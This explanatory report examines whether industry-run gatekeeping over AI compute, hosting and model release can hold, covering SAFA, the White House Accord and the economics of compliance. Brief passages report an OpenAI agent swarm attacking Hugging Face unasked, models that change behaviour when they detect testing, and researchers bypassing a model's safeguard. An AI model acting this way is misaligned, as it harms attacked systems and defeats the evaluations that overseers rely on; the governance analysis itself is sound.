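# How long can industry-run gatekeeping over AI compute and model release last?

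## What is industry-run gatekeeping, and where are the gates in AI?

Industry-run gatekeeping is a form of private regulation in which firms in an industry, or a body they fund, write rules about who may use a channel that the industry's products have to pass through, and enforce them by refusing access. For films, one such channel is cinemas. A frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day) needs data centres full of specialised chips for training, and then a way to reach users. Each of these points is a gate if someone there can refuse access.

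Suppose a lab finishes a model that its rivals think is unsafe. The company that rents chips to the lab could end the lease. A cloud company could leave the model out of the catalogue it offers business customers, and Apple or Google could keep the lab's app off phones. But if the lab publishes the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), anyone can copy the file, and nobody can recall the copies.

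The lease in this example resembles a real one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power in Memphis. SpaceX trains a competing model, Grok-5, at one of the same sites. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports that either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX's later agreements with Google and the start-up Reflection AI have similar exit terms.

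### What counts as industry-run

Lawyers have long used "gatekeeper" to mean an outsider, such as an auditor, who can stop misconduct by withholding a signature that a company needs. In AI, the gatekeeper is usually a supplier of the firm it can block, and often a competitor as well.

Gatekeeping becomes industry-run when several firms agree on a rule, or hand it to a common body, so that a firm refused by one is also refused by the others. Holding a gate does not by itself make SpaceX part of such a scheme. If it ended Anthropic's lease because it disliked a model, that would be one supplier's decision, and Anthropic could turn to another supplier that had not agreed to refuse it.

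A lab's policy for its own models falls short of this too. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and had moved the early training of its next one from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes. No other lab had to follow. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, put the difficulty in general terms: each company can slow its own pace and none can slow the others. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the labs' voluntary commitments, and considered the commitments the weakest design of the six. They were also, he noted, the arrangement that actually operates for the most capable systems. (The ratings are one analyst's.)

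Under government licensing, the state writes the rules, and a firm that goes ahead without permission breaks the law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a version in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a similar system. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block commercial releases as well as training and deployment inside the company.

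A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. A supervised SRO does this under a government agency, which makes it a middle option between private rules and a licence. The usual example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers.

Some proposals would move from one category to another over time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a testing body modelled on FINRA, funded by the labs and backed by the US government. Under his plan, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would move from something close to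 industry-run gatekeeping towards something close to a licence. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). How such a body should be classified depends mainly on whether a government agency backs its refusals.

### The gates along the supply chain

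A model passes, or can pass, eight points on its way from silicon to a user's phone.

| Stage | Who can refuse whom | Does a refusal still work after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A designer such as Nvidia can decline to sell to a cloud company or a lab | No; the buyer keeps a working chip |
| Chip manufacture | A manufacturer such as TSMC can decline a designer's order | No, except for future orders |
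| Data centres and cloud rental | The operator can turn a lab away or cut it off | Yes, once any notice period ends |
| Training | The lab can stop its own run; its compute provider can cut the power to compute | Only until the run ends |
| The developer's own interface | The lab can refuse a user | Yes |
| Cloud model catalogues | The cloud company can refuse a lab's model, or a customer | Yes |
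| Repositories of downloadable models | The repository can refuse or delete a file | No, for copies that people already hold |
| App stores | The store's owner can reject or remove an app | In part |

Chip designers and manufacturers are far from the training of any particular model. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips to other firms' designs, takes orders from designers and cannot see what a lab will train on the finished chips. Its position is still strong. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing names the dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability. But refusing to sell chips is a blunt form of control, because a lab may still be able to rent the same chips from a cloud company, and a designer cannot take back chips it has already sold.

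Renting out compute gives finer control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a "compute provider" as a firm that makes computing resources available for AI, and places these firms between the chip makers and the labs. Many developers rent because data centres are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale. A provider can restrict a customer's access, decline to host a model, or disable a system that is already misbehaving. Heim and colleagues proposed these powers as a support for law, with a regulator behind the provider. In a voluntary scheme, providers would have the same technical ability but without the regulator's authority.

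Some developers own their data centres or belong to a company that does. This is vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of supply, and it leaves no outside data-centre owner to refuse the developer compute. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover such firms too, so that a lab could not escape them by labelling its usage internal. A private agreement can include the same requirement, but the same company would then be both gatekeeper and applicant.

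Training is a gate only until the run ends. During the run, a compute provider can prevent the model from being completed, or at least delay it, by withdrawing its chips. Afterwards, the lab has the weights and can copy them to another data centre, so cutting the lab off forces it to move but doesn't affect the model.

Most users use a model through the developer's website or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on machines the lab controls, so the lab can close one account or withdraw the model from everyone. Governments can also make use of this control. TechCentral writes that the shutdown of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful systems overnight.

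Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer models from several developers in their cloud catalogues, and they can hold a model back without refusing to list it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the big clouds, which also sell their own models, could favour those in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic also says in the filing that checks on customers vary with the channel they come through, so how strictly a lab screens its direct customers only partly determines who can use its models.

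Repositories such as Hugging Face host models that people can download and run themselves. A repository can refuse or delete a file, which slows its spread, but anyone who has a copy can post it elsewhere. Publishing a model also weakens its built-in safeguards, because anyone with the weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways of controlling models in use in *Beyond Training* and found that fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model, but controls on the platform around it can survive.

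App stores are the last gate and matter least for safety. Apple or Google can reject an app, but users can still open the lab's website in their phone's browser. Removing an app later stops new downloads, but whether installed copies keep working depends mainly on the lab, since they rely on its servers.

The gates on this list differ in whether access can be revoked once it is granted. Whoever operates the machines can take back a rented chip or a hosted model, but nobody can take back a sold chip or published weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions in general is real only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand. A body that controls access to hosted models can correct a mistake once it notices it, but a body that controls publication can't undo a release, so a single violation by one member is enough to cause all the harm the rule was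 meant to prevent.

Revocable access also has limits. SpaceX's exit clause takes 90 days to take effect, so a lab under notice could serve an unsafe model for three months before losing the chips. And if someone steals a hosted model's weights, the lab can't revoke the thief's access. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to make the weights harder to steal.

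### The body and its grip

In this report, a gate's durability means how long its refusals still determine what reaches users. The body that runs the gate, including the association, its staff and its published standards, may survive much longer, since it needs little more than its members' fees. The gate can lose control without any announcement, for instance if labs keep submitting models for review while customers adopt others that were never reviewed.

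It is hard to measure how much control a gatekeeping body has over its members. A body that has never refused anything may have deterred every member from misbehaving, or may be unable to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest treating a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. They consider the most informative measure to be how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary, and they advise against counting stops. Their measure seems right for gates too, but it requires a record of what the firm had planned to do, which firms rarely publish.

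### Four questions for judging a gate

Four questions go most of the way towards predicting whether a grip will hold:

1. How much of the supply passes through the gate?
2. Does anyone see a breach?
3. What does a refusal cost the firm that receives it?
4. Do the gate's owners gain by enforcing?

A gate can cover less over time even if the gate itself doesn't change. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so work that takes a leading data centre today will later run on ordinary machines. Ansari adds that a model can make up for a smaller training run by doing more computation each time it answers. In his hypothetical example, a capability that would normally need 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the system tries repeatedly or reasons at greater length. The newest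 models still take a great deal of computing power to train and to serve at scale, so a gate at the data centre could still control this year's frontier models after losing control of last year's. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, are outside the gate from the day of release.

What a gatekeeper can see depends on whether it supplies the compute or hosts the model. Heim and colleagues concluded that a compute provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from ordinary use and estimate its size. The provider could not tell what data the model was trained on, or whether the lab had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The lab that hosts a model sees more. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool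 to try to break into roughly 30 targets, though a few of the attempts had succeeded.

Breaches inside a lab are even harder to detect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it postponed, or will see the day the run begins. The post acknowledges that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. IBTimes UK also reports that six employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, have access to Anthropic's internal tools, although Anthropic can redact specified confidential information. Even full access has a limit, because recent models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Rost notes.

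How much a refusal hurts a firm depends on what it loses before it finds a substitute. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX covers about 325,000 of Nvidia's chips, and few compute providers could replace those in 90 days. By contrast, a model that one repository rejects can appear on another the same afternoon. *The Tragedy of Productivity* dismisses voluntary self-regulation because it has no enforcement. This argument is persuasive for a body that can only criticise its members, but less so when the members jointly control something the offender cannot do without and they would actually withhold it.

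Whether owners would withhold access depends on what they would gain or lose by doing so. SpaceX would give up $1.25 billion a month by refusing Anthropic on safety grounds. According to 凤凰网, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that in a shortage SpaceX could instead end the lease and offer a new one at two or three times the price, and Musk replied that the clause works both ways and SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing power became cheap. Owners may also gain from strictness for reasons unrelated to safety. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench the large labs, because only they can afford to comply. Such gatekeeping could keep newcomers out for years without restricting the owners' own models.

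## What shared gatekeeping has the AI industry set up so far?

The AI industry has mostly made pledges. By early December 2026 it had one working association, a voluntary accord with the White House, an international declaration and several plans. None of these could stop a company from training or releasing a model. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, comes closest to gatekeeping. It does not appear to have launched, and its founders have not said what it could do to a lab that ignored it.

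### The Frontier Model Forum

The oldest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in July 2023. Its *Membership* page also lists Amazon and Meta. To join, a firm must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of taking safety and security seriously, and will contribute to the Forum's work. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier lab that was still not a member in July 2026.

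xAI has kept training and releasing models outside the Frontier Model Forum, but it misses the information that members share. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deal that every member signed, after a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers on what they could share. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the signing to March 2025, about 20 months after the Forum's launch. The deal covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards), threats, and worrying new capabilities. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have used them to write guidance on requests that could serve cyber or biological attacks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Outsiders can't easily check the Forum's account because the exchange is confidential.

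The information-sharing agreement helps members learn about dangers that another lab has already met. It does much less to show whether a member is keeping its promises, since none of the three categories covers a lab's own breach of a safety commitment. It also doesn't commit members to use their strongest power, which is to refuse service to a lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and run cloud catalogues, so a lab that all three refused would be in serious trouble.

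### Hassabis's testing body

The push for stronger shared gatekeeping came after the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it complained had no rules or protocol, TechCentral reports.

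In a post on X on 14 July, Demis Hassabis proposed his alternative, a testing body funded by the labs. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Review up to 30 days before release would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

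The voluntary stage would rely mostly on reputation. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a mark of prestige because it would show that a lab was at the frontier. That might attract a lab that wants recognition, but it seems a weak reason for a lab in a hurry to wait 30 days. In the compulsory stage, failing the test would keep a model out of the American market. The US government would have to enforce this, and Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to submit their models.

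The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI backed the plan within a day, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Dario Amodei had already argued in June for a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. In late July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator resembling FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, but the two sides did not.

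### Amodei's three steps

The next proposal covered speed as well as testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay released on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model repository Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage, and that similar but milder incidents at other labs, including his own, showed the problem was not unique to OpenAI.

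His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access of the kind an employee has. They check whether the lab follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
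3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would make breaches easier to detect, which matters for any later rule. But the duties he lists are checking, reporting and assessing, not halting a training run or a release. A shared limit on progress would be much closer to gatekeeping. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

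According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Sam Altman and Musk publicly supported the essay, and Hassabis linked it to his own proposal. Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body overseeing them all.

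### SAFA, the private version

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American reporting. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told the three labs to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

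So the labs went ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* broke the news on 24 September, citing people familiar with the plan, and most of what other outlets have published about SAFA comes from that report. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier only that the three companies were working on a standards body. The details below therefore deserve some caution.

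SAFA would have four jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*:

- support for outside organisations that test models before release
- guidelines on how labs report safety and security incidents
- definitions of what the labs' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice
- qualifications for independent auditors of models and labs

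The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members thought it lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional tests. How SAFA and CAISI would divide the work was also undecided.

Enforcement is the largest gap, since nobody has set out SAFA's powers. As described, SAFA might plausibly withhold only its recognition of an auditor, and a lab could still release a model after hiring an auditor that SAFA considered unqualified. Withholding recognition would matter if others relied on it, for example if cloud companies agreed to list only models checked by a recognised auditor. None of the four planned jobs includes such a rule.

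SAFA's other weakness is its coverage. 李 writes that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would write the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify. Starting with the three founders would leave out many of the developers who publish their weights, whose releases nobody can recall. There is still a case for it, since the founders have agreed to take part and their models are among the most capable.

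For chief executive, SAFA's founders considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI until the end of June, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Krishnan had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before sale. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but they would have a conflict of interest to manage because SAFA would set standards for evaluators like METR and labs like OpenAI. Reports differ on how far the search had got. ETV Bharat says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says the group had not formally contacted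 some of the people on its list.

As of early December, SAFA is most safely described as a planned body with a provisional name. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and in late September they were still discussing who might run it and whether it would test anything. An aggregator site claimed in early October that SAFA had launched, but that is probably wrong.

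### The White House Accord and the Paris call

On 29 September, five days after the news of SAFA, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that they agreed to:

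1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. But the Accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as The National Law Review points out. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. Nor does it require a board committee to delay a release after a damning audit.

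Trump called the Accord morally binding. It might also have some indirect legal force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a lab that publicly promised these controls and then failed to provide them. But such a case would come after the lab broke its promise, and the lab wouldn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

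The Accord had no timetable for two months, until officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on one, according to CNA's report of a White House statement. The statement lists SpaceX where the Accord listed xAI. The timetable has two deadlines, neither of which has arrived. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should have announced a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

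The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and possibly before SAFA is in place to say which auditors are qualified. The early audits may well follow whatever terms each company and its auditor agree on.

Meta signed the Accord even though Zuckerberg had rejected coordination. The Accord fits his position fairly well, because each company monitors its own models, chooses its own auditor and reports to its own board. Nvidia, which sells the chips that the others need, also signed, but nothing in the four layers requires it to stop supplying a company that fails an audit.

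The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French lab Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warnings, and to shut their systems down when something goes badly wrong, BetaKit reports. They also promised to disclose the capabilities and risks of their frontier models and to follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The shutdown promise is the most demanding, but each company would decide for itself when to shut down its own system.

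### Which of these are gates?

None of them is a gate today.

| Arrangement | Who is in it | Penalty for a breach | Status, early December 2026 | Can it refuse anyone anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None known; sharing is voluntary | Operating since 2023 | Membership only |
| Hassabis's testing body | Nobody yet; the labs would fund it | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Proposal | Not at first; US deployment in its later stage |
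| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic, for embedded evaluators only | None | Anthropic has committed itself to the first step; the rest is a proposal | No |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Not set out | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Undecided; perhaps recognition of auditors |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None in the text | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December | No |
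| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies | Unclear | Open to new signatures | No |

The Accord, the Paris call and Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators are pledges. The Forum is a group for sharing information. Hassabis's testing body would become a gatekeeper if the US government made its tests compulsory, and SAFA could become one if its founders gave it something to withhold. Even the pledges cover different sets of firms, and only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all four of the Forum, the SAFA group, the Accord and the Paris call.

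### Are pledges worth having?

Supporters argue that the industry can act now, while legislation may take years. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways of shutting down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a survey of the field by the lawyer Tam. Some states have moved faster. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Accord's signatories are due to have auditors at least a year earlier.

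They also argue that labs know things regulators don't. The National Law Review's analysis says detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while a general duty to have effective controls and get them tested may stay useful longer. The Cato Institute likes the freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing. It adds that audits would leave a record, which could help a court decide whether a lab was reckless or unlucky.

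The argument from expertise supports letting labs help write the tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide what happens after a failure. The argument from speed depends on how much the firms are promising. They agreed on the Accord quickly, but it has no penalties. The Forum needed 20 months to agree on sharing information, which burdens its members far less than delaying a release would.

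Critics mainly reply that members will set rules they can already meet, and the Accord gives them some support. Anthropic had promised to let in outside evaluators 17 days before it signed the Accord, which calls for an outside evaluator, so that layer required little change from Anthropic. The "minimum internal standards" due in January are internal, and a company is unlikely to fail a minimum it writes itself. Meta or xAI may have more to change, but that will be hard to tell without published audits.

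Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because ignoring them had real consequences, and that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". In the reporting on SAFA, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

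Other critics fear that SAFA would be too strict, at least for outsiders, and could become a barrier to entry that shuts open-source developers out of writing the standards. This fear is compatible with the complaint about easy rules, because a standard that matches what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do would add almost nothing to their costs but could be very expensive for a small developer.

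*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each called again for tighter guardrails on advanced AI and pointed to their own recent decisions to hold models back. This counts against the most cynical reading, that the labs want only rules without consequences, because they would then have little reason to keep asking for more. But they also have a commercial reason to want rules that bind their rivals, since a pledge binds only the firms that make it. The Cato Institute, which broadly favours the Accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier lab declined to follow it. A court might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care, but until then the new lab could release its model without breaking any promise.

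## Why would competing firms keep to a gate they run themselves?

A lab that signs up to shared rules can break them later, and competition gives it a reason to. Thomas (2026) describes this pressure in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers to rivals that don't wait, and may lose the investors who would have funded the computing power for its next model.

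A gate run by competitors lasts only while each of them expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rules. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in cartels, which are groups of firms that agree not to undercut one another. Each member does best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

### When does compliance pay?

Suppose a firm earns C a month while it complies. If it defects, it earns D a month for T months, until the others catch and punish it, and P a month from then on. The firm values money less the longer it has to wait for it, at a monthly discount factor of d. If d is 0.97, a dollar due next month is worth 97 cents today.

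A firm that complies for good earns C + Cd + Cd<sup>2</sup> and so on, which adds up to

C / (1 − d).

A firm that defects earns D for T months and P afterwards, which is worth

[D(1 − d<sup>T</sup>) + Pd<sup>T</sup>] / (1 − d).

Compliance pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Cancelling (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d<sup>T</sup> ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

On the right, D − C is what the firm gains each month by defecting, and D − P is how far its monthly income falls once the punishment starts. On the left, d<sup>T</sup> shrinks as T grows, because a firm gives less weight to a punishment two years away than to one next month.

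In an invented example, C = 100, D = 150 and P = 80, all in millions of dollars, and d = 0.97. The right-hand side is then 50/70, or about 0.71, and 0.97<sup>T</sup> stays above that for about 11 months. The firm complies if the others can catch and punish a breach within that time, and defects if they need longer. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case (invented numbers) | (D − C)/(D − P) | Monthly discount factor | Longest delay before the firm defects |
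|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.71 | 0.97 | about 11 months |
| 5% chance each month that the race ends | 0.71 | 0.92 | about 4 months |
| Outside supply lowers C to 90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | about 5 months |
| Exclusion from distribution lowers P to 20 | 0.38 | 0.97 | about 31 months |
| Race and outside supply together | 0.86 | 0.92 | under 2 months |
| Race and exclusion together | 0.38 | 0.92 | almost 12 months |

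The race matters because a punishment deters a firm only if the firm expects to be around to suffer it. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone wins outright, after which a firm's record at the gate no longer affects its income, the firm's monthly discount factor falls from 0.97 to about 0.92 (0.97 × 0.95). A penalty due in a year may then come too late to deter the firm.

Outside supply makes complying less profitable. If customers can get a similar model that never went through the gate, such as one with published weights, members who waited their turn lose sales. (Outside supply would probably lower D and P a little too, but the example ignores this.) If C fell to 80, a firm would earn no more by complying than it would while being punished, so even the quickest punishment would not deter cheating.

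Exclusion has the opposite effect. If cloud catalogues and compute providers all refuse a firm that breaks the rules, its income falls to 20, so even a slow-moving body can deter it. But in a race, exclusion only returns the tolerated delay to roughly its starting level. With both a race and outside supply, the 90 days' notice in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is already longer than the tolerated delay, even if someone notices the breach on the first day.

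A cartel holds together more easily when it has few members. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the textbook model, in which n equal firms share a monopoly's profit and a cheat can take nearly all of it for one period before the cartel collapses. If the firms expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, each does at least as well by keeping to the agreement when the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Frontier AI has few firms, so it looks promising on this count.

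A cartel, though, raises its members' profits by keeping prices high, which is why C is above P. A safety gate mostly costs its members money, so C will be above P only if something else makes it so, such as a penalty, customers who pay more for safer models, or the threat of a law that the industry can avoid by behaving well.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Unlike the firms in the example, AI labs aren't identical. A lab that is behind might earn 70 by complying and 60 after being punished, but still make 150 by rushing out a model. It would comply only if punishment came in less than four months. Levenstein and Suslow describe how a "maverick" firm of this kind causes trouble for a cartel, and add that a very large firm can also be hard to discipline if the others are small. If the leaders comply only as long as everyone does, the gate lasts only until the least patient member stops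 complying.

The arithmetic also assumes that everyone eventually agrees there was a breach. In the starting case, if the chance of ever proving a breach were below 71%, even instant punishment afterwards wouldn't deter the firm. The body may also punish innocent firms. In one well-known model that Levenstein and Suslow discuss, firms can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen, so price wars break out even when everybody has kept the agreement.

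Firms may also comply because they share a reputation. If the public blames every lab for one lab's accident, a big company has some reason to behave well, and even to help weaker rivals do so, regardless of the penalties. A small lab can leave it to the big ones to protect the industry's reputation.

Finally, some firms value safety for its own sake. If a lab's leaders disliked cheating enough to count it as a loss of 20 a month, D would in effect be 130 and the lab would tolerate a delay of almost 17 months. But caring about safety doesn't always favour compliance. A lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals may decide that falling behind them would be the more dangerous choice. Anthropic made roughly this argument in February 2026.

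### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

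Anthropic's old pledge was already conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the first version, from 2023, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the clause to cover any rival that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Since the February rewrite, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

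In a repeated game, two firms that begin by cooperating and retaliate only when the other cheats can cooperate indefinitely, but if each waits for the other to go first, cooperation never begins. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, still includes an appendix of conditional commitments related to competitors. Those commitments apply only if others act first and Anthropic is confident that they have.

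Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something about as drastic. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Any pledge has this weakness if the firm it would hold back also decides when it applies.

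Karnofsky also shows how hard it would be for anyone else to decide. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work and a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A committee of Anthropic's rivals would probably have found it at least as hard to decide.

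Critics read the change as a broken promise. Many people had taken the pause as binding, and Anthropic had let them, for which Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty about that. They still worried that a pause would have been a credible alarm, which a published report on the risks can't replace, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They also thought that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. (In June and September, Dario Amodei did push harder.)

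Thomas sides with Anthropic on one point, arguing that competition left it no choice, but that seems too strong. Karnofsky writes that he favoured nearly all the changes, had pressed for them for about a year, and doesn't even think of the race as a coordination problem. His account fits poorly with the company's official explanation. Anthropic's pause in November also suggests that it had some choice.

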